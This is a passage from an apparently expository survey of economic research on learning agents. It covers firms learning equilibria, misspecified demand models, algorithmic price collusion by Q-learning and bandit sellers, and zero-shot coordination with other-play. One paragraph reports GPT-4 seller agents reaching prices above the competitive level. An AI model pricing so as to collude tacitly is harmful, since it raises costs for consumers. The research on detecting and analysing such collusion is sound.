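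The firms' epochs don't have to end at the same time either. Each epoch can exceed a common base length by a random amount up to a fixed limit. These differences in timing matter less as epochs get longer. In the experiments below, the limit was 200 periods, so after 130 epochs two firms could be at most 26,000 periods apart, while the latest epoch lasted about 72 million periods.

### What happens while firms learn

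Chu and colleagues simulated two firms with cost parameters of 20 and 30 for about 720 million periods, repeating each experiment 200 times. Across three levels of stickiness, the error shrank with exponents between 0.249 and 0.274, close to the predicted 0.25. According to the fitted curves, at s = 0.2 both parts of the policies came within 1% of equilibrium only after about 70 million periods, or over two years at one period per second.

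The table compares the equilibrium with outcomes before the firms reached it. Total surplus is the firms' profits plus the consumers' gains. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which is 0.5 if two firms produce equal amounts.

| Measure | Equilibrium, s = 0.2 | While learning | Equilibrium, s = 0.8 | While learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 48.82 | Lower | 48.02 | Swings around equilibrium |
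| Firm 1's profit | 395.62 | Lower | 386.24 | Lower, with a larger gap |
| Firm 2's profit | 168.71 | Lower | 160.08 | Lower |
| Total surplus | 772.63 | Slightly higher | 784.42 | Lower |
| Concentration | 0.5220 | Higher | 0.5237 | Higher, with a larger gap |

Consumers can therefore gain from the firms' mistakes when prices adjust quickly, but society as a whole loses when prices are very sticky.

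A regulator could speed up learning by publishing the market's total output. Each firm could then subtract its own output, estimate the true price equation, and separately estimate how the others respond to the price. At s = 0.8, firms came within 1% of equilibrium about six times as fast, and the losses in profits and surplus were smaller. The other firm's random variation, previously noise, became useful data. But firms that use this information know they have competitors.

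The rule also worked fairly well when the relation between output and price was slightly curved. The firms' outputs, which were typically between 10 and 30 units, settled about 0.2 to 0.4 units from equilibrium. The outputs could not get closer because the equilibrium policies were curved and the firms used only linear ones.

### When best responses overshoot

A unique equilibrium does not guarantee convergence. In another experiment, with four firms, b = 2 and s = 0.2, all 200 runs ended in lasting oscillations. The firms alternated between two sets of policies, each of which was the best response to the other.

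A simplified calculation, in which firms care only about the current period's profit, shows why. If each of three rivals produces one more unit, the next price falls by 3 × 1.6 = 4.8, and the fourth firm's best response is to cut its output by 4.8/4.2 = 1.14 units. When all four firms respond at once, each overshoot is therefore 1.14 times the last. With three firms the factor is 0.76, so the overshooting dies out. For the original game with four firms, Chu and colleagues calculated a factor of 1.116 near the equilibrium. Firms that took turns would converge in the simplified version, but in the theorem the epochs grow at a common rate, which makes all firms revise their policies at nearly the same time.

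In a third experiment, the equilibrium was stable, but firms could react so strongly to the price that some policies multiplied the price's deviations by up to 2.4 each period. The price exploded in 52% of runs, and the firms reached the equilibrium in the rest. In a game with two stable equilibria, where some policies could also make the state explode, 29% of runs reached one of the equilibria, 36% oscillated and 35% exploded.

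### Shops that fit a monopolist's demand curve

In revenue management, the study of how firms set prices, researchers had conjectured that a monopolist's demand model might take in the effects of competition by itself, according to Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015). This is what happens in the kettle market, but it doesn't always work when shops choose prices. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, use an example in which each of two shops sells

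1 − (own price) + ½ (rival's price)

units at no cost. The Nash price is 2/3, and the price that maximises their joint profit is 1, which Baek and colleagues call the monopoly price.

A shop that ignores its rival fits a straight line to its own prices and sales. Suppose that in its data, the rival's price tends to be r higher whenever its own price is 1 higher. The shop then estimates that raising its price by 1 loses only 1 − r/2 sales, because the rival's higher price has sent it some customers. Its best price p under the fitted line is where sales equal the price times this slope. If both shops settle at p, then 1 − p/2 = p(1 − r/2), so

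p = 1 / (1.5 − 0.5r).

The shops charge the Nash price if r is 0, 0.8 if r is 0.5, and the monopoly price if r is 1. In this case, leaving out the competitor biases the shop's estimate of the effect of its own price, which is the one coefficient it needs to get right.

In *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, Cooper and colleagues studied such shops when the shops run no deliberate experiments. As Baek and colleagues describe the result, prices can settle below, at or above the Nash price, depending on the initial history. But the proof constructs a special history for each price, so it doesn't show which prices are likely.

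Baek and colleagues instead let shops begin with independent random prices, then repeatedly fit a line to their whole history and charge the price that looks best. Suppose both start around 0.5. Each shop's first estimate is nearly unbiased, so both move up to about 0.625. Their histories now include a period when both prices were low and a period when both were higher. This makes r positive, so both raise their prices again. If the initial variation is very small, they end up at the monopoly price of 1, without the rewards and punishments that researchers have found among Q-learning sellers. Shops that start around 0.9 first lower their prices together, but this also raises r. Once r reaches 0.78, a price of 0.9 looks best to both, and they stay there.

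More initial variation brings prices closer to the Nash price because it weakens the correlation. The outcome can also depend on chance. When both simulated shops started with prices around 0.66, just below the Nash price, prices stayed near Nash in about a quarter of runs and moved close to the monopoly price in most of the others.

### Which assumption makes the difference

Shops can avoid this bias by continuing to vary their prices independently. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies shops that keep refitting their models to their whole history. If the shops' price experiments shrink over time, average prices can settle at any of a continuum of levels. If the experiments stay the same size, prices converge to the Nash equilibrium, provided the experiments are large enough relative to the shops' effects on each other. In simulations of 18 markets that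 violated this condition by a wide margin, prices still converged.

Using only recent data also helps, because it removes the old common movements. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) studies sellers who fit only their latest batch of experiments. The experiments shrink as the batches grow, much as they do in the kettle market. If the experiments are independent, prices converge to Nash under a stability condition. If sellers can't see rivals' prices and the experiments are positively correlated, prices settle above Nash. In the two-shop example, suppose each shop tests a slightly higher or lower price with equal probability, and both move the same way three quarters of the time. Then r is 0.5 and the price is 0.8. As the shops' experiments become identical, the price approaches 1.

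| Study | Data used | Experiments | Where prices settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | Whole history | None | Depends on the start |
| Baek and colleagues | Whole history | Independent, at the start only | Often above Nash |
| Wu and Zeevi | Whole history | Independent, fading | Depends on chance |
| Wu and Zeevi | Whole history | Independent, constant size | Nash |
| Light and Wang | Latest batch | Independent, shrinking | Nash |
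| Light and Wang, rivals' prices unseen | Latest batch | Positively correlated, shrinking | Above Nash |
| Chu and colleagues | Latest epoch | Independent, shrinking | Nash |

The key assumption is that a seller's experiments are unrelated, in the data it fits, to anything its equation leaves out. Firms in the kettle market react to one another, but only through the price, which each firm includes in its equation. Each firm also fits only the latest epoch, which excludes the periods when both firms were changing their policies together. If they fitted their whole history, those changes could bias their estimates as they do in Baek and colleagues' model, though Chu and colleagues did not test this.

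Whether real shops end up above Nash therefore depends partly on whether they keep experimenting. Wu and Zeevi argue that shops have a reason to experiment, because a shop whose prices vary much more than its rivals' learns to best-respond to them, while the others generally keep losing revenue. But in the two-shop example, constantly making random price changes with a standard deviation of 0.05 costs a shop about 0.6% of its equilibrium revenue. Wu and Zeevi found that shops that include rivals' prices in their model avoid this lasting cost and earn more than shops that ignore those prices. A shop that simply fits past data and never experiments again is closer to the case that Baek and colleagues studied.

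### What the firms still share

Firms in the kettle market don't need to know how many competitors they have, exchange messages or take different roles. But the theorem assumes that they all use the same kind of rule, with linear policies, see the same price, and lengthen their epochs at the same rate. If firm 1's epochs doubled in length while firm 2's grew by 10%, firm 2 would change its policy about seven times during each of firm 1's epochs. Firm 1 would then fit one equation to several different policies, which the theorem does not allow.

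The firms must not share random numbers. If two copies of one program used the same seed and exploration settings, their random outputs would rise and fall together. In the example with b = 0.3 and s = 0.2, each firm would estimate that an extra unit lowers the next price by 0.48 instead of 0.24. Both would produce too little, and the price would settle above its equilibrium level.

If a rival follows a fixed linear policy, the learner's model fits it exactly and leads to a best response. The theorem doesn't cover a rival that changes its policy in every period. In the related pricing model, Wu and Zeevi allow some shops to account for their rivals' prices and others to ignore them. Prices still converge to Nash equilibrium if the shops that ignore their rivals keep experimenting enough and the shops' effects on each other are weak enough.

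## Pricing algorithms that learn to charge high prices

Firms that leave their rivals out of a demand model can end up charging too much because they misread their sales data. Q-learning sellers fit no demand model, but in many simulations they also learn to charge well above the Nash price. Economists call this algorithmic collusion, although some reserve the term for sellers who punish price cuts. In most of these simulations, the sellers run the same program with the same settings and change prices at the same time. Firms that chose their programs separately might behave differently.

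### Two copies in one market

Much of this research builds on a market simulated by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

units per round, so a lower price wins some of the rival's customers but not all of them. The Nash price is about 1.47, at which each seller earns 0.223. They would earn the most together at about 1.92, with 0.337 each.

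Each seller runs Q-learning and treats the two prices of the previous round as the state, so it can learn to react to a price cut. It explores often at first and less and less over time. Researchers measure the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is a seller's average profit, π_N its profit at the Nash price and π_M its profit at the price that is best for both. The gain is 0 for competitive sellers and 1 for a perfect cartel.

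In the main experiments, both sellers used the same learning rule, step size, discount factor and exploration schedule. Their profit gain averaged about 85%, which corresponds to a profit of roughly 0.32 per round for each seller. When one seller cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Calvano and colleagues also found high prices when the sellers had different costs or demand, and when the number of sellers changed.

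### Spontaneous coupling

Punishing a rival requires memory of past prices, but Q-learners can keep prices high even without memory, as Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. Their players keep one estimate for each action and do not know what the other player did. In their game, each of two players has two dollars and either keeps them or invests them in a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the price war between the two shops.

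The price war illustrates the mechanism. Suppose each shop values only the current round's payoff. After each round, it moves its estimate for the price it charged a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. It charges the price with the higher estimate, except when it occasionally experiments.

1. Both shops charge the high price and earn 0.5 each, so their estimates for it settle at 0.5.
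2. Now and then a shop tries the low price and earns 0.8. If its estimate for the low price starts at 0.3, five such trials raise it to 0.505.
3. The shop that gets there first, shop 1, switches to the low price. Shop 2 now earns nothing, so its estimate for the high price falls and it soon switches too.
4. Both shops earn 0.2, and their estimates for the low price fall. Their estimates for the high price don't change, because neither shop is charging it.
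5. Once the low price looks worse than the high one, the shops go back to the high price.

The table shows the shops from shop 1's fifth trial, when shop 2 has made three. Each pair lists the estimate for the high price first.

| Round | Prices of shops 1 and 2 | Payoffs | Shop 1's estimates afterwards | Shop 2's estimates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.500 and 0.505 | 0.450 and 0.436 |
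| 1 | Low, high | 0.8 and 0 | 0.500 and 0.534 | 0.405 and 0.436 |
| 2 | Low, low | 0.2 each | 0.500 and 0.501 | 0.405 and 0.412 |
| 3 | Low, low | 0.2 each | 0.500 and 0.471 | 0.405 and 0.391 |
| 4 | High, high | 0.5 each | 0.500 and 0.471 | 0.415 and 0.391 |

Both shops return to the high price in round 4. Shop 1's estimate for the high price still dates from when both shops charged it. Shop 1 never learns what it would earn by charging the high price alone, because shop 2 returns to it in the same round.

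The cycle depends on chosen-action updating, which makes a shop learn about its two prices at very different speeds. A shop that picks a random price 10% of the time charges its preferred price in 95% of rounds and the other in 5%, so it updates the first estimate 19 times as often. More exploration narrows this difference. For players with the same settings and starting values, Banchio and Mantegazza replaced the random updates with their averages and found that cooperation can last only if the exploration rate is below

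1 − √((2 − g)/g),

which is 67% for g = 1.8. The same calculation for the price war gives a limit of about 33%. At 10% exploration, shops with suitable starting estimates prefer the high price 94% of the time, while others settle on the low price for good.

Coupling also appears in simulations where the players start with different estimates, but large differences in learning speed disrupt it more. In simulations from *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026), a player that explores more than its rival learns sooner that undercutting is profitable. It gains while the slower player keeps cooperating, and the two cooperate less overall.

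Coupling ends if a shop can work out what its other price would have earned and updates both estimates in every round. The low price earns 0.3 more than the high one if the rival charges the high price, and 0.2 more if the rival charges the low one. Let G be the estimate for the low price minus the estimate for the high price. With a step size of 0.1, each round sets

G ← 0.9 G + 0.1 × (0.2 or 0.3),

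so G becomes positive and stays positive, whatever the rival does. Banchio and Mantegazza proved this more generally. If a game has an action that is best against everything the others might do, a learner that updates all its estimates at the same speed will learn it, even if the other players use different rules. To do this, a seller must know enough about demand to calculate the profits it would have made at other prices.

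### Which bandit algorithms collude

Bandit algorithms are simpler still, since they average each action's past payoffs and do not look ahead. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) asked which bandit algorithms collude when two sellers use the same one and neither knows the other exists.

The answer depends on how often the sellers' prices coincide while they learn. In the price war, let m_H be the share of a shop's high-price rounds in which the rival also charged the high price, and m_L the corresponding share for the low price. The shop's average payoff is 0.5 m_H from the high price and 0.8 − 0.6 m_L from the low one, so the high price looks better if

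0.5 m_H + 0.6 m_L > 0.8.

If the shops choose independently and each charges the high price in a fraction q of rounds, the left side is 0.6 − 0.1q, which is always too small. If their prices always match, the left side is 1.1.

| Algorithm used by both shops | How it explores | Price in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, fixed rate | Picks a random price at a constant rate forever | Always low |
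| Explore-then-commit | Picks random prices for a set time, then keeps the best | Sometimes high, but rarely after long exploration |
| Epsilon-greedy, fading rate | Picks random prices less and less often | Sometimes high |
| Upper confidence bound | Adds a bonus to prices it has tried less often, without randomness | Always high |

With explore-then-commit, the chance that sellers end at the high price falls exponentially the longer they explore. In the price war, Douglas and colleagues' approximation gives a chance below 1% after 50 random rounds. With exploration that fades slowly, collusion is likely if sellers earn less than about a quarter as much at the low price as at the high one. The shops in the price war earn 40% as much at the low price, so they would usually end there.

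The last row of the table holds because deterministic copies always take the same action. This kept the two robots colliding at the warehouse doors, but it prevents the shops from undercutting each other. Each shop sees only payoffs of 0.5 from the high price and 0.2 from the low one, so it concludes that the high price is better. Breaking ties at random does little to separate the shops. If shop 1 starts with the high price and shop 2 with the low one, each then tries the price it has not yet used. After two rounds, both have earned 0 from the high price and 0.8 from the low one, and from then on they move together.

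Douglas and colleagues then made the sellers less alike. In 73,000 simulated games with random payoffs, they gave two upper-confidence-bound sellers bonuses of different sizes, and 41.3% of the games ended in collusion. In another 71,000 games, one seller started up to 99 rounds before the other, and 37.7% ended in collusion. Small changes in the settings could reverse the outcome, so a regulator who knew both programs might still have to run them to predict the price.

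Sellers could rule out this kind of collusion by exploring at a fixed rate forever, but they have little reason to, because the algorithms that can collude are also the ones that work best for a lone seller. A lone seller that keeps charging random prices loses money in proportion to the number of rounds, while those algorithms lose less and less per round.

### Q-learners that remember one round

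Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that players who see what both did in the previous round can learn a policy called Pavlov. They cooperate if both chose the same action in the previous round, and defect if their actions differed. If only one player defects, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again.

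Pavlov lasts only if a player loses more by defecting once than it gains. This means the discount factor γ must exceed the one-time gain from defecting divided by the loss in the round of punishment. In the price war both are 0.3, so γ would have to exceed 1, and one round of punishment is never quite enough. In the investment game with g = 1.8, a player gains 0.2 by keeping its money while the other invests, then loses 1.6 when neither invests, so any γ above 0.125 is enough.

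With γ = 0.6, two players who begin by never investing can learn to cooperate as follows.

1. They keep their money and earn 2 in every round, so their estimate for doing this again falls towards 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5.
2. Their estimate for investing after such a round starts between 5 and 6.5. It eventually becomes the higher of the two, and both invest and earn 3.6.
3. After a round in which both invested, they still prefer to keep their money, so they alternate. Their estimate for keeping it after such a round falls towards 6.5, the value of alternating.
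4. Their estimate for investing again starts between 6.5 and 9, so it eventually becomes the higher one. They then invest in every round, which is worth 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9.

The players make each of these changes together because they share one Q-table. Bertrand and colleagues call this self-play, but it is a much stricter condition than two players running the same rule with separate tables. A designer must also choose starting values in the right ranges. With small steps and rare exploration, the players reach a cooperative policy with high probability. In simulations where they explored 20% of the time, they never reached one.

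Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on the shared table. They cite simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn in which players with separate tables repeatedly changed policies but played Pavlov most of the time. The behaviour may therefore depend less on sharing a table than the proof does.

### Prices that change at different times

Two shops rarely change their prices at the same moment. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let each seller update its price at random times. Whenever one seller updates, the other also updates with probability q, so they always update together when q = 1 and never do when q = 0. The collusion index is the profit gain calculated from the sellers' joint profit.

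Without memory, sellers hardly colluded when q was low. At q = 0, the index was close to that of competitive sellers, which can reach 0.043 in this market because sellers choose from a list of 20 prices. At a given exploration rate, the index rose with q.

The earlier example shows why. After round 3, both shops prefer the high price. If only shop 1 can change its price, it earns nothing in round 4, and its estimate for the high price falls from 0.5 to 0.45. That is below its estimate of 0.471 for the low price, so it returns to the low price at its next update. Conjeaud and colleagues also had two sellers update at the same time for 100,000 updates, then had each update on its own schedule. The sellers then stopped returning to the high price together and charged the low price most of the time.

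Sellers with memory need a common clock less if they have good information about each other.

| What a seller sees of its rival's price | Separate clocks (q = 0) | Common clock (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About competitive | Collusion, if exploration is rare |
| Average since its own last update | Barely above sellers who choose at random | Collusion with punishment |
| Current price | Strong collusion with punishment | Strong collusion with punishment |

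A seller who sees the current price can react to a cut at its next update. An average mixes prices from before and after the cut, so it's harder to tell what the rival has done. These results come from only ten runs for each value of q.

A shared clock helped players who learn in common phases reach an equilibrium, but here it helps sellers stay away from one. This matters for regulation because some rules impose a shared clock. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, most researchers who have studied the rule find that it raised prices. Germany also publishes petrol prices but does not make stations change them together, and publication increased competition there. The two markets may differ in other ways, and the Australian rule is older than most pricing software.

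### Partners that trained apart

In the simulations described so far, sellers compete against the same rivals they learned with. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) argue in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that real firms would train their programs before using them, because random prices are expensive in a real market. In a setup based on Calvano and colleagues' market, the exploration rate falls below 1% only after about 1.15 million rounds. A shop that changed its price every minute would need more than two years to reach that point.

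Eschenbaum and colleagues trained pairs of sellers separately and then matched sellers from different pairs. All the sellers had the same learning rule and settings, but collusion consistently broke down, and they mostly charged Nash prices. Each seller had learned to respond to its own partner's behavior. Collusion returned if the sellers continued to learn, but this took so many rounds that Eschenbaum and colleagues consider it unlikely in a real market. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) somewhat weakens the objection that collusion takes too long to learn, because sellers with neural networks learned to collude faster than Q-learners in some of its runs.

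Limiting what sellers can see makes collusion more robust. When each seller could react only to its own last price, collusion in some markets survived when sellers were paired with new rivals. The sellers had to learn simpler patterns that also worked with rivals they had not trained with. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their programs, even if each firm then trains its own.

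### A game between designers

A firm that chooses its own settings would choose the most profitable ones. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, therefore treat the choice of settings as a game between two designers, in which each designer's payoff is the average profit of its program. As in an efficient learning equilibrium, the learning rules themselves have to be best responses to each other.

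The two programs are Q-learners that choose whole-number prices from 0 to 6 and see each other's last price. Customers buy only from the cheaper seller, and they buy 6 − p units at price p. If the prices are equal, the sellers split the sales. At the competitive price of 1, each seller earns 2.5 per round. At a price of 3, each would earn 4.5, but a seller that cut its price to 2 while the other stayed at 3 would earn 8.

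Each designer picks one of ten values each for the step size, the exploration rate and the discount factor. This gives 1,000 programs and a million pairs. Carissimo and colleagues ran every pair 40 times for 40,000 rounds, which would have taken a single processor about 4,630 days.

Only one of the million pairs is an equilibrium. In it, both designers choose a step size of 0.12, a discount factor of 0.22 and an exploration rate of 0.278, so the programs pick a random price more than a quarter of the time. Prices jump around, and average profits are only slightly above the competitive level. These settings are also the best response to most of the other 999 programs.

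The most collusive pairs are those where neither designer could earn more without the other earning less. All of them are asymmetric. Typically, one program learns fast, often tries random prices and gives future profits a lot of weight, while the other learns slowly, rarely tries random prices and gives most weight to profit in the current round. The second program earns more because it exploits the first one's random prices. No designer acting alone would choose the first program, so Carissimo and colleagues conclude that somebody must have arranged the pair. They conclude the same about the steady high prices in earlier studies, since a designer could earn more by changing the settings that produced them.

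The simulations support this second conclusion less well. Carissimo and colleagues argue that no competitive designer would choose the exploration rates used in earlier studies, which fade over time, but all million pairs in the simulations have fixed rates. Their designers also count the profits lost during learning, whereas a firm that trained its program in advance would care more about profits afterwards.

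Conjeaud reaches nearly the opposite conclusion when designers care only about long-run average profits. His programs have no memory, and each designer chooses only an exploration rate. In every equilibrium, both designers earn more than at the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The proof relies on each designer being able to choose not to explore. In the price war, suppose shop 1 never explores and shop 2 picks a random price 10% of the time. Shop 1 settles on the low price and earns 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.23, more than the 0.2 a competitive shop earns. Shop 2 earns only 0.19, so it would rather choose another rate.

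The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. Conjeaud calls any profit above the Nash level collusive, and by that standard Carissimo and colleagues' equilibrium is probably collusive too. He also finds that designers choose more exploration than would be best for them jointly, which lowers prices. In both studies, competing designers earn more than the Nash profit but less than they could together.

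### Whether a common supplier is enough

Carissimo and colleagues count settings as explicit collusion if they raise both firms' profits and are not best responses to each other. This makes their conclusion partly a matter of definition. Two shops that rent the same program and keep its default settings have not agreed on anything, even though their settings are not best responses. The test that Carissimo and colleagues propose for regulators could also flag both shops, because it counts smooth prices, or prices far above the competitive level, as evidence against competitive design.

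Douglas and colleagues take the opposite view, that a distributor selling one learning algorithm to competing firms may raise prices without meaning to, because copies tend to charge similar prices in similar situations. Their theorem on deterministic bandits supports this, since it requires only two copies of a standard textbook algorithm. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, also considered central pricing programs a more urgent problem than programs that teach themselves to collude. He thought it too early to change the law for self-taught collusion, but saw a possible case for new rules on central programs.

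Common suppliers of pricing algorithms do exist. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports that companies increasingly sell self-learning pricing software to less sophisticated sellers on platforms such as Amazon. These sellers are unlikely to test a million pairs of settings before changing a default, so they get little protection from the fact that a skilled designer would choose other settings.

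However, a common supplier is not always enough for collusion. Eschenbaum and colleagues' sellers had the same rule and settings, but collusion still broke down because they had trained with different partners. A supplier could avoid this by training two programs together and giving one to each shop, or by letting the shops' programs learn in the same market. It could also synchronise their price changes. Carissimo and colleagues' most collusive pairs were asymmetric, so a supplier that gave everyone the same settings would not produce them. But Calvano and colleagues' sellers reached high prices with identical settings.

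A supplier may also have its own reasons to raise prices. Carissimo and colleagues point out that platforms increasingly give pricing programs to their sellers, and that such a platform has a conflict of interest because it can choose all the settings jointly. One company can then coordinate prices without the sellers knowing. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than theirs, which is that firms that tune their programs against each other will tend to move away from highly collusive settings, but firms can arrive at such settings without any agreement.

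Many firms could also build their sellers on the same language model. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two simulated sellers, both using GPT-4, set prices for 300 rounds. The sellers reached prices above the Nash level, and small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. Unlike Q-learners, they did not need a million rounds of joint training, so pairing them with new competitors might do less to protect customers from high prices.

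The distinction matters in US antitrust law because courts usually look for evidence of an agreement, not just high prices. Evidence from real markets is inconclusive. Bertrand and colleagues cite research which found that German petrol stations' margins rose after pricing software spread, but only where several competitors used it. The programs may have learned to collude, or the stations may have shared a supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, so the simulations may not describe the programs firms use.

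### What the sellers share

| High prices among | What the sellers share | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners without memory | Chosen-action updating and a clock | Competitive prices if one updates all its estimates or their clocks are separate |
| Deterministic bandits | Rule, settings and starting date | Collusion in roughly two games out of five |
| Q-learners in Bertrand and colleagues' proof | One Q-table with suitable starting values | No proof, but cooperation most of the time in simulations |
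| Q-learners that see past prices | Rule, settings and joint training | Nash prices with a new partner |

The sellers don't need to know they have a competitor in the first two cases, and they don't need messages or different roles in any of the cases. They also don't always need the same learning rule. Conjeaud cites simulations by Juan Manuel Sanchez-Cartas and Evangelos Katsamakas in which a Q-learner without memory faced a particle swarm, a method that searches for good prices by moving many candidate solutions at once. Both sellers still charged more than the competitive price.

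In the price war, a rival that never changes its price ends the coupling, because a Q-learning shop that keeps exploring then learns its best response, which is the low price whatever the rival charges.

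## Agents trained separately with the same algorithm

In the pricing simulations, sellers that had learned to collude with one partner mostly fell back to Nash prices with another, which benefited their customers. When agents share a goal, failing to coordinate with a new partner hurts all of them. For example, two companies might train delivery robots in separate laboratories with the same published algorithm, and the robots might then meet in a narrow corridor. Researchers call the problem of coordinating in such a first meeting zero-shot coordination. The designers can agree on a learning rule in advance, but their agents cannot train or practice together before they play.

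### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a small game. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and they get no reward unless they pull the same one. The reward for a match is 1 on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth.

The usual way to train a team is self-play, which in this field means that the partners learn together in a single training run. Once the partners match on a lever that pays 1, they pull it more often, and soon they pull it every time. Which of the nine levers they settle on depends on chance, so another run will probably end at a different one. Two agents from separate runs match with probability 1/9, so their expected payoff is about 0.11.

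If both pulled the tenth lever, they would earn 0.9, about eight times as much. Like Crawford and Haller's players, they have no common names for their actions, so the tenth lever is the only one both can identify. Self-play never settles on it, because partners who train together can always earn more by matching on another lever. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, self-play agents earned 1 with their own partners but rarely matched agents from other runs.

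### Other-play

Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called other-play, which keeps agents from relying on arbitrary labels. It uses the game's symmetries, which are relabellings of states, actions and observations that leave the game itself unchanged. If J is the team's expected payoff and φ is a symmetry drawn at random, other-play looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ that maximise

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ].

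In the lever game, a symmetry can rearrange the nine levers that pay 1 in any way, but it must leave the tenth, which pays 0.9, in place. An agent that always pulls the same one of the nine therefore trains with a partner that seems to pull one of them at random, and earns 0.11 on average. An agent that pulls the tenth earns 0.9, so both agents learn to pull it.

In practice, the programmer gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every training episode and leaves the rest of the learning algorithm unchanged. The programmer must know the symmetries beforehand.

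Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. Swapping the five colours leaves the game unchanged, which gives 120 symmetries. The researchers added other-play to SAD, then the leading learning algorithm for Hanabi, and trained 12 agents with each method. Agents trained with the same method then played one another, a test called cross-play.

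| Training method | Score with own partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents trained without other-play invented private codes. One hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play removed codes that depend on particular colours, but one agent still used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

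### Several solutions to one objective

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best rule that designers without common labels could agree on. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that this argument has a gap because it assumes that other-play has only one solution.

In the label-free coordination game, the players are designers and their strategies are learning algorithms. Each designer receives the same game with its labels randomly changed, trains a whole team on it and keeps one agent from that team. The kept agents then play together. The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm that gets the highest reward when every designer uses it.

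Other-play can fail in a game with two levers and two rounds. The players earn 1 in each round if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. They can match in the first round only by luck. If they do, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they don't, they choose at random again. Either plan earns

½ × (1 + 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = 0.5

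on average, and both plans are optimal under other-play. But if one designer's agent repeats and the other's switches, they earn ½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = −0.5. If training finds each plan half the time, separately trained agents average 0, no better than if they had chosen at random in both rounds.

Treutlein and colleagues suggested that incompatible solutions may also explain why SAD agents with other-play lost over 8 points in Hanabi when they changed partners.

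Their remedy is a common tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several policies with other-play, scores them with the same function and keeps the highest-scoring one. The function replaces all labels in a record of play with the order in which they first appeared, then uses a neural network with fixed random weights to turn the record into a number. Suppose this function always ranks repeating above switching. A designer who trains one policy has a 50% chance of getting one that repeats, and training five raises the chance of getting at least one to 97%. In experiments with up to 32 policies per designer, separately trained agents came close to the best possible payoff.

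Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play with tie-breaking solves the label-free coordination problem, but they did not consider this a satisfactory answer. The tie-breaking relies on random weights, which are themselves an arbitrary convention, and zero-shot coordination was meant to do without such conventions. They concluded that designers should be allowed to share only high-level ideas for an algorithm, not random seeds, parameters or code, though they acknowledged that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

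### Whether the code has to match

Most researchers have tested zero-shot methods under much easier conditions by running one program several times with different random seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this makes other-play look better than it is. They built 22 implementations that differed in details such as network type, initial weights, step-size schedule and discount factor. They trained eight policies with each implementation, 176 in all, on Yokai, a newer cooperative game. They then discarded the 11 implementations whose agents scored below 5 on average with their own partners.

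| Partners | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs of the same implementation | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

Differences in code therefore did no measurable harm. Designers could apply the same filter without meeting, since it uses only their own agents' scores. But all the remaining implementations used networks with memory, so they were more alike than independent designers' programs might be. A single team also made all the variants, so none of the differences came from misreading someone else's description of the algorithm. Wolski and colleagues note that they tested only one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method.

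Agents still scored lower with strangers than with their own partners, even when the strangers were trained with the same code. With its own partners, every remaining implementation averaged at least 5.

### A setting that prevents private codes

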